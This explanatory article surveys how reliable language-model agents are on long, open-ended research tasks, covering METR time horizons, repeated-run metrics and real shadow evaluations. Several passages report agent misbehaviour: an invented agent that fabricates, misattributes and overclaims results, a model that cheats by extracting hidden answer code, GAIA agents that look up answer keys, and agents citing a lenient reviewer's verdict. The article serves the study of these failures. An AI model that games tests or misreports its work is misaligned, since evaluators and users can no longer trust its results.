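# How reliable are language-model agents on long, open-ended research tasks?

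## What is a long open-ended research task, and what would it mean to do one reliably?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a short piece of code, other software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as text, which it uses to choose the next action. The loop continues until the model stops or hits a limit. People now give agents whole investigations that last hours or days, in which the agent searches the literature, writes code, runs experiments and reports what it found. The person who commissioned the work usually sees only the report. Roughly, the agent is reliable if that person can safely act on the report.

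### How an agent works

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance and the model carries out each one, from agents, in which the model decides on the steps as it goes. Research tends to need an agent because the result of one search or experiment determines what is worth trying next, so nobody can fix the steps in advance.

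A model can only write text, so it acts through tools, which are functions it calls by writing a request in a set format (for example, to run code or open a page). The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, manages memory and runs the model in a loop. On each pass, the scaffold sends the model the instructions and the history of the run so far, the model writes some reasoning and a request, and the scaffold executes the request and adds the output to the history. The full record of steps, tool calls and outputs in one run is called the trajectory. The agent can check facts only through tool outputs, so a sentence in its final report is worth something only if it traces back to one of them.

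The history cannot grow forever, because a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages all accumulate in the window (He 2026, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*), and the model's recall of its contents gets worse well before it is full.

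Long runs therefore depend on compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary so that the run fits the context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how the model in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, summarises its history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The guide warns that a summary that cuts too much can lose a detail that turns out to matter later. An agent can also keep notes in a file outside the window and read them back later.

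Another way around the limit is to split the work. A lead agent can hand parts of it to subagents, each with a fresh context window. A subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, so the lead agent writes about searches whose raw results never entered its own context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that saves its plan to memory, starts several subagents that search in parallel, reads what they return and decides whether to start more. A separate agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources.

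### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Making a failing test pass is a verifiable task, meaning that a program or a proof checker can mark the result right or wrong. The agent can run the test repeatedly and use each failure to correct its next attempt. The test also settles disputes about what the agent achieved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. The agent succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database, which anyone can check.

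"Find out whether this method works, and why" is an open-ended task. It has no answer key and no single score, so the agent must decide what would count as success. It has to choose what data to test the method on, what to compare it with, and how large an improvement would matter. If the first experiment shows nothing, the agent must judge whether the method is bad or the experiment was too small. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that an agent cannot make such decisions by hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping whichever ones raise a score. No score exists for choosing the right hypotheses, or for recognising that an approach has failed and it is time to start over.

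An open-ended investigation contains many small parts that can be verified (the code runs, the file downloads, the table adds up), and an agent can get every one of them right without answering the question it was given. Grading the whole investigation is harder, because the standard for "correct" or "thorough" differs between a market survey and a scientific paper, and experts disagree even within one field. The graders are either human experts or LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's work, usually against written criteria. Anthropic advises checking these judges frequently against expert opinion.

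Length is separate from open-endedness. Evaluators usually measure it with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which they predict an agent will succeed at a stated rate such as 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily run for two hours, and it is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A thousand one-hour problems also do not make a thousand-hour task, because a task is long in the relevant sense when its later steps depend on earlier ones, as in debugging a system where each repair exposes a new fault. But METR builds its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, so a long time horizon is only indirect evidence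 about open-ended work.

### An invented investigation

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A national statistics office runs household surveys in which some people leave the income question blank. It has an old method for estimating the missing incomes and is considering a new one. A researcher there asks an agent to use twelve public surveys to find out whether the new method is more accurate, and why. The basic test is to hide some of the incomes that people did report, have each method estimate them, and compare the estimates with the hidden values.

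1. The agent writes a plan. It will use all twelve surveys and tune both methods with equal care. It will hide answers in a realistic pattern, in which richer households leave the question blank more often. A last experiment will explain any difference.
2. It searches for earlier comparisons and takes notes on four papers. If its report later cites a fifth paper that no search returned, that is fabrication: reporting a result, source or action that has no basis in the run.
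3. It downloads the surveys. Four of them require a registration that it cannot complete, which leaves eight.
4. It sets up the two methods. The published code for the new one will not run, so the agent writes a simplified version of its own.
5. It hides the answers. The realistic pattern requires a model of who refuses to answer, while hiding answers at random takes one line of code. The agent hides them at random "for now" and never returns to the point. This is drift, a gradual departure from the instructions, plan or question that the agent was given.
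6. It tunes the methods, trying forty settings for the new one and leaving the old one on its defaults.
7. It runs a pilot on one survey. The new method's error is 12% lower.
8. It runs the main experiment on eight surveys, and two of the jobs crash. Across the other six the new method's error is 3% lower on average, though it is higher on two of them. The context window fills up at about this point, and compaction leaves a summary that contains the 12% figure without the words "pilot, one survey".
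9. It starts the experiment that should explain the difference, switching off one component of the new method. The job runs out of time and produces no number. If the agent nonetheless reports that the gain vanished without this component, it has fabricated a finding.
10. It writes the report. It gives 12% as the result of the main experiment, which is misattribution: reporting a real number from the run as if it came from a different experiment, metric or run. It writes that it compared the methods on twelve surveys when six comparisons finished, which is overclaiming: reporting more work, or more success, than the trajectory shows. It recommends that the office switch to the new method. That is an unsupported conclusion, one that does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is real.

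These categories overlap somewhat. For example, an agent that tested six surveys but claims to have tested twelve has also fabricated six tests. Distinguishing the categories is still useful because a checker has to look for them in different places. Searching the trajectory is enough to show that the component experiment's result is missing, but the same search will find "12%" and satisfy a hurried checker. Only someone who checks which experiment produced that number will catch the mistake.

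The flaw in the recommendation is even harder to catch. Suppose the agent had honestly reported a 3% gain on six surveys. Every figure would match the log, but the advice would still be unsound. Trying forty settings for one method and only one for the other could produce a 3% difference by itself, and results on values hidden at random are weak evidence about surveys in which rich people don't answer. To see this, a reader would need some knowledge of statistics and would have to examine the agent's choices about hiding and tuning, which caused no error message but affected every later step.

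The agent was at fault for changing the plan without a reason connected to the question and for leaving the change out of its report. The change alone would not have been a fault, because human researchers often change their plans and random gaps are a reasonable first approximation. A reliable agent might have met all the same obstacles and still given the office a usable result, by reporting that its own simplified version of the new method did slightly better on six surveys with random gaps, after unequal tuning, and that it did not know why.

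### Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time

Reliability means how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, and how bad its failures are, as distinct from its average success rate. Suppose two agents, A and B, each carry out the same hundred investigations, which experts grade as sound or unsound. Both get 80 right. Agent A always fails on the same 20, all of which involve data collected over time. Agent B has a one-in-five chance of failing on any investigation, independently each time it tries.

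A single round of testing cannot distinguish agent A from agent B. If each agent repeats every investigation five times, A gets the same 80 right in all five rounds. B gets any given investigation right all five times with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so we would expect it to get only about 33 of the hundred right every time. A's owner can send investigations that use data collected over time to a human statistician and trust the rest, but B's owner has no such rule. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, on the condition that the failing tasks can be identified. This condition matters because if A's 20 failures had nothing visible in common, its owner would know no more about the next new investigation than B's owner does.

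Agent B looks much better on verifiable tasks. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and a proof checker will pick out a successful one. In open-ended work, no program can pick the sound report out of the five. A majority vote would help if the reports gave yes-or-no answers and their errors were independent (three or more of the five would be right about 94% of the time), but reports that measured different things can't be combined by voting. Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. METR describes tasks of similar length on which the same agent always succeeds, always fails, or varies from one run to the next.

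Reliability involves more than consistency across repeats. An agent is robust if it performs equally well after someone rewords the request or renames a column in the data. It is predictable if its stated confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong. The definition also covers the severity of failures, because an average counts a badly formatted table and a deleted database as one failure each. All of these have formal measures. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent good enough never to fail would also be reliable, but reply that current agents are far from that point. They also grant that consistency is not always desirable. Two sound investigations may well take different routes, and an agent for brainstorming should vary its output. In research, it is mainly the conclusion that should stay the same.

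### Why a wrong report can cost more than an admitted failure

An agent that reports "I could not settle this" and one that reports a false finding both count as failures in a success rate. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue instead that a system is behaving successfully and reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or passes the matter to a person.

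A hypothetical example shows why. Of 100 investigations, 20 fail, and a person needs five days to redo each one. If the agent admits all 20 failures, redoing them takes 100 days. If it presents them as findings, the office has 100 reports that look finished and can't tell which 20 are bad. Checking every report at two days each takes 200 days, and redoing the bad ones brings the total to 300, even if the checks miss nothing. Skipping the checks is better only if acting on a false finding does less than 15 days' worth of damage on average. Switching to a worse method for estimating incomes would probably do far more damage, because other people would use the estimates and some would never hear of a correction.

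Pan and colleagues cite two cases in which wrong output reached the people who relied on it. A report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government contained apparent AI-generated errors, including nonexistent references and an invented court quotation. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

An agent that admits failure still leaves the task undone, and one that abstained from everything would be useless. How much unreliability is tolerable depends partly on whether someone reviews the output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. Review offers less protection in a long investigation, because the reviewer did not watch the run, and checking the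 report properly can mean reading days of trajectory or repeating the experiments.

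## How is reliability on long tasks measured?

Measuring reliability takes hundreds of runs, too many to review by hand, so evaluators test agents mostly on tasks that can be checked automatically. They measure the length of task an agent can complete, compare repeated runs of the same task, or compare the agent's stated confidence with its results.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first establishes how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts (if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours). Where METR has no reliable human time, it mostly uses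 an expert's estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced the current set of 228 tasks in January 2026. They range in length from about a second to more than 20 hours.

The agent then attempts every task in six separate runs, with a cap on time and tokens. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. It assumes that the chance of success falls with the length of the task, t, along an S-shaped curve called a logistic:

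chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR picks the values of h and β that best match the agent's passes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting that chance to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For example, METR estimated in March 2026 that h was 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. If β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is only about 20 seconds.

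METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on, and a few broken tasks could skew the result. It would also require many runs, since an agent would have to succeed about 300 times in a row before an evaluator could be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the others, but the trend alone doesn't show how short that horizon is now.

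A two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do half of all the work that takes people two hours. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelance contractor would be, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. The tasks come mainly from three technical fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and in later work they scored substantially lower when METR graded their work holistically instead of with a program.

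The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The set has few tasks that long. Only 31 of the 228 take eight hours or more, and METR had successfully timed people on just five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and METR calculates that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. No task is longer than 30 hours. If an agent passes most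 of the long tasks, its 50% point depends on the few it fails and on the shape METR assumed for the curve.

METR's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 show how sensitive the time horizon is to the task data. In one, an analyst changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This improved the agent's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so the real failures there had forced a shallower slope, which put the 50% point at longer tasks. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled. In another check, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

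METR thinks its choice of tasks matters more than any of these modelling decisions, most of which change the estimates by less than the margin of error. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. When two models' estimated horizons differ by 20% or 30%, it is hard to tell which model is ahead.

### Three time horizons for one model

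In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same set of runs, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

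METR counts a run as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

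METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

The standard rule counts a run in which the model cheats as a failure. That suits someone who wants the work done, because the work is still undone, but it may understate what the model is capable of, since a cheating run tells us little about whether the model could have done the task honestly. A time horizon calculated under this rule therefore reflects both the model's skill and its tendency to follow instructions. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The horizon also depends on detection, because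 any cheating that reviewers miss counts as success.

### One success in k tries, or k successes in a row

Evaluators who care about repeated runs use two measures with confusingly similar names. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is pass@k. The chance that all k succeed is pass^k. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, independently each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

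Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, pass@8 is almost 100%, but pass^8 is 43%. At a 50% success rate, pass@8 is 99.6% and pass^8 is 0.4%. Evaluators can use pass@k when a proof checker picks out the good attempt, but pass^k is a better measure when somebody acts on the result of every run.

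Across a whole benchmark, the gap between the two kinds of figure also indicates how failures are distributed across tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier result for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single try and 25% of the time on all eight tries. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded on all eight tries only 2% of the time. If it had always failed on the same tasks, like agent A in the previous section, the figure would have stayed at 61%. GPT-4o was evidently in between, with some tasks that it nearly always got right and many on which the outcome varied.

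### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail |
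| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools sometimes fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool names, divided by normal accuracy |
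| | Prompt | Accuracy after rewording of the request, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
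| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are, on tasks that have any |

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, p, and compute (2p − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task with p = 0.9 scores 0.8², or 0.64. At p = 0.5 the score is 0, because another run is as likely to fail as to succeed. At p = 0.1 the score is also 0.64, because consistent failure counts the same as consistent success.

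High consistency is a good sign only when accuracy is also high, because a task on which every run fails gets a perfect score for consistency. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, solved 20.5% of one set of tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.76, according to its page on the Princeton group's dashboard. A broken test can also raise consistency. The group found that a missing software component had made its agents fail every spreadsheet task of a certain format.

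The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs, one failure lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can never split evenly. The preprint of the paper used a different formula, which gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. The group corrected this for the final version, as it explains on its dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Outcome-consistency scores from the preprint are therefore not comparable with current ones.

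### Calibration and discrimination

To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent after each run how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it got the task right. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks for which it states 70%, and likewise at other levels. Discrimination measures how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. Random confidence scores would get about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

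Suppose two agents each succeed on 70 of 100 tasks. The first reports 70% confidence on every task. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is no better than chance, so its owner knows that about 30 results are wrong but not which ones. The second reports 95% confidence on every task it got right and 85% on every task it got wrong. It is badly calibrated, since it never succeeds when it reports 85%, but an owner who noticed this could send exactly the 30 wrong results for review. Rabanser and colleagues' overall measure of predictability, which is based on the Brier score, is 0.79 for the first agent and 0.78 for the second, so anyone who plans to check only the doubtful results needs to look at discrimination separately.

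A model can be good at calibration and poor at discrimination, or the reverse. On the dashboard, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.63 for calibration and 0.77 for discrimination on a set of general research questions. The later Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.79 for calibration but only 0.57 for discrimination. Its confidence was closer to its real success rate overall, but was little help to a user deciding which answers to double-check.

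### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. For safety, an LLM judge checks the agent's trajectory for broken rules, such as an unauthorised change to a booking, and rates how serious they are. The safety score is one minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations.

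Rabanser and colleagues report the safety score separately because averaging it with the other scores would hide rare catastrophes. An agent that does something catastrophic on 1% of tasks and breaks no rules on the rest has a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to about 0.85. The researchers recommend treating safety as a hard constraint that an agent must meet whatever its other scores are. Even reported separately, a score of 0.99 looks reassuring, so a buyer would also want to know what the agent did on the 1% of tasks where it broke the rules.

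### What the researchers tested and found

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and an agent passes if the booking database ends up in the right state. The study uses only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

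In one study, researchers ran every task five times. They then repeated the tests with reworded requests, with altered data formats, and with a 20% chance of a simulated fault on each tool call. Where possible, they also turned off the randomness in how models choose words. They note that agents may be less consistent in settings that need this randomness for the best accuracy.

The scores below come from the dashboard's pages on Google's models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5.

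| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
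| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

All three of the newer models were less consistent on GAIA, which leaves more choices to the agent, than on τ-bench, and the difference was largest for GPT-5.5. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some lost much of their accuracy when the researchers reworded the request. The paper suggests that rewording does more damage in GAIA because a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to search differently, and later steps then build on the misunderstanding. On both benchmarks, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

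Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, average accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. This is partly because the robustness scores, which are close to 1 for most agents, make up a third of the overall score. Outcome consistency, which is probably what most users mean by reliability, makes up only a ninth. Because the overall score combines different measures, Claude 3 Haiku's 0.70 is not a success rate.

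The researchers also had to stop agents from looking up the answers. In some GAIA runs, the agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answer key, and the test's own files included the correct answers in a folder that agents could open. The researchers blocked both routes for the final version. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, a program had marked answers as correct without checking how the agent got them.

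### What changes as tasks get longer

Neither GAIA nor τ-bench tests long tasks. The study stopped each GAIA run after ten minutes and each τ-bench run after five. Khanal and colleagues made task length the main variable. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four ranges of estimated human completion time. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, giving 23,392 runs. With the basic scaffold, average success on a single try fell as the tasks got longer.

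| Human time | Success on a single try |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

For several models, the fall was steeper than a constant failure rate per step would produce. The ranking also changed. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first of the ten models on the shortest tasks, with 94.9%, but fourth on the longest, with 66.7%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were about level on short tasks (75.8% and 74.7%) but 20 points apart on the longest (34.3% and 54.5%), so a short test would have been a poor guide to which of them to use for long work.

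Since a long task can fail after most of the work is done, Khanal and colleagues also give partial credit. They divide each task into three to six weighted parts and add up the weights of the parts the agent completes. In a task to repair slow database code, finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20, and passing the tests 0.20. Scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest in software engineering, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls. Human time is evidently only a rough guide to how long a task is for an agent, which is also a problem for METR's measure.

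Two of the paper's other measures are less convincing. One is the variance amplification factor, which compares how much success rates vary among longer tasks with how much they vary among shorter ones. The four strongest models had factors of 2.4 to 2.6, which the paper interprets as a sign of capability. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is largest when p is 50%. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 93.3% on the two shorter ranges of task length to 83.2% on the two longer ones, which alone would multiply the variance by about 2.2. Its reported factor is 2.5, so the measure adds little information beyond the success rates.

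The meltdown onset point is supposed to mark the step at which an agent stops making coherent progress. It measures the variety of tools an agent uses and, at the paper's threshold, flags a run only if at least four different tools appear in five consecutive calls. That could easily be ordinary work, while an agent stuck repeating one call would not be flagged. The finding that DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its longest tasks is therefore weak evidence of incoherence.

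The second scaffold gave agents a notepad whose contents the software repeated to the model at every step. On the two longer ranges, it made six of the ten models worse and left four roughly unchanged. Khanal and colleagues attribute the worse results to the extra calls and the space the notes took up. They limited each run to 120,000 input tokens and 70 steps, so agents with higher limits might benefit more from notes. Those limits may also account for some of the decline on long tasks. They did not test the leading proprietary models, which they expect to be more reliable.

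### Which parts of research these measures miss

All of these tests have success criteria fixed in advance, so the agent never has to decide which comparison would be fair or how much evidence is enough. Bad decisions on those two points ruined the recommendation in the statistics office example. Partial credit has the same limit, because someone must know the parts of a correct solution before the agent starts.

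Without an answer key, consistency can mislead. Suppose the office ran its investigation five times, and each time the agent hid incomes at random because that took only one line of code. All five reports might agree in recommending the new method because the agent took the same shortcut each time.

The tests also provide little evidence of whether a report matches the work behind it. Rabanser and colleagues come closest to checking this, since they instruct their LLM safety judge to flag false statements, invented facts and misquoted sources in GAIA runs. But in the dashboard's GAIA results, the judge flagged violations on no more than 2% of tasks for any agent, including one that answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly. An agent that gives a wrong answer has usually stated something false, so the judge probably missed most of these cases. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that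 LLM judges have reliability problems.

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition can't yet be applied directly to agents, because it requires an agreed idea of failure, a known range of demands and fixed operating conditions, and agents don't yet have any of these. They list how errors build up over sessions of several hours or days as an open question.

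Agents would also need to state their confidence in each claim. A single number after each run is enough for a question with one short answer, but a research report makes dozens of claims. The statistics office would need to know how far to trust each one: that six comparisons finished, that the new method's error was 3% lower, and that the difference would hold up in surveys where rich people refuse to answer.

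## What happens when agents are given real open research questions?

Researchers who test an agent on a real open question have to grade its answer without an answer key. Four studies from the second half of 2026 did this in different ways. The agents ran experiments, fixed broken software and wrote whole papers with little help. None of the agents met the standard the researchers had set, and many of the agents' papers misdescribed the work behind them.

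### Why peer review is a weak test

One way to test agents on open research is to submit their papers to scientific conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them, and a few papers have passed. In 2025 the AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Another company, Intology, reported that a language-research conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript.

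Kirgis and colleagues give several reasons to discount such results. Chance plays a large part in conference decisions. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed in a second round. (The two figures are compatible because both committees reject most papers. If each accepts 25 out of 100 and they agree on only half of those, they disagree on about 25.)

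Blind review also hides failed attempts. An agent can write a paper cheaply, so a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one in. This is the pass@k measure from the previous section, which is a bad guide to the quality of a typical paper. Acceptance also doesn't show that a paper is correct. A reviewer may have only a few hours and little knowledge of the subject, and NeurIPS does not ask reviewers to verify every line.

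### Two questions, six days and $3,000

Kirgis and colleagues use what they call a shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the central question of a research paper. Because the paper is not yet public, the agent cannot look up the findings or remember them from its training. The researchers who wrote the paper, who have already spent months on the problem, grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

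They used two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS 2026. The first, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas of language models, meaning the stable traits in how a model behaves. The agent had to find out whether it could separate a persona into individual traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

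The second question, from a group at the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy falls without warning when new data stops resembling the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect this drop without knowing the right answers for the new data, and that would not go off when the data had changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to use a property specific to this kind of model.

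Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days on a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 of model credits per question, rented GPUs (the chips that run machine-learning experiments), its own virtual computer and full web access. It could start subagents, one of which acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

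People stepped in three times. They fixed a bug in the scaffold, asked for a rewrite because the first versions were very hard to understand, and added a sixth day to the original five because both agents had stopped with drafts that their own reviewer rated a "Weak Reject".

### What the original authors thought of the papers

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
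| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The agent had picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) for no stated reason, and its results did not extend to a set of ten. It measured each trait mainly by the share of words in the model's output that appeared on a list typical of that trait. But the agent had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so this share could rise even if the model had picked up only the vocabulary. The paper also reports that, in a fair comparison, changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique.

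In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent then proposed an alarm based only on the model's outputs. The alarm beat two published methods on data that the agent had altered. On real data, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the agent did not run the two published methods on that data. Nguyen could not tell exactly what the alarm was because the main text and an appendix described different procedures. Both closely followed earlier work.

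The literature reviews also impressed both reviewers, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. Africa thought one minor result was significant: a model could learn to sound like a misaligned model without giving badly misaligned answers. Nguyen praised how honestly the TabPFN paper described its limitations.

The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired four rented machines that kept crashing, collected reviews by email and wrote a single script to reproduce all the results. Twelve collaborators had made predictions beforehand. Eleven of them answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix, and nine expected that they would. The group was more realistic about the papers, giving a median 30% chance that the original authors would rate a paper a weak accept or better.

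### Five ways the runs went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five failures they found in the logs. The first was poor judgement about what publishable research requires. Each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small synthetic or hand-made dataset, and dropped it when the test failed. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so a failed test was weak grounds for giving up. Because the agents tried their best ideas first, they ended up with their weakest ones. The TabPFN agent went through six approaches in its first 14 hours.

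The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. It described the personas agent's traits as "the friendliest possible case", for example. But it listed the serious objections among many trivial ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. One outside tool was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

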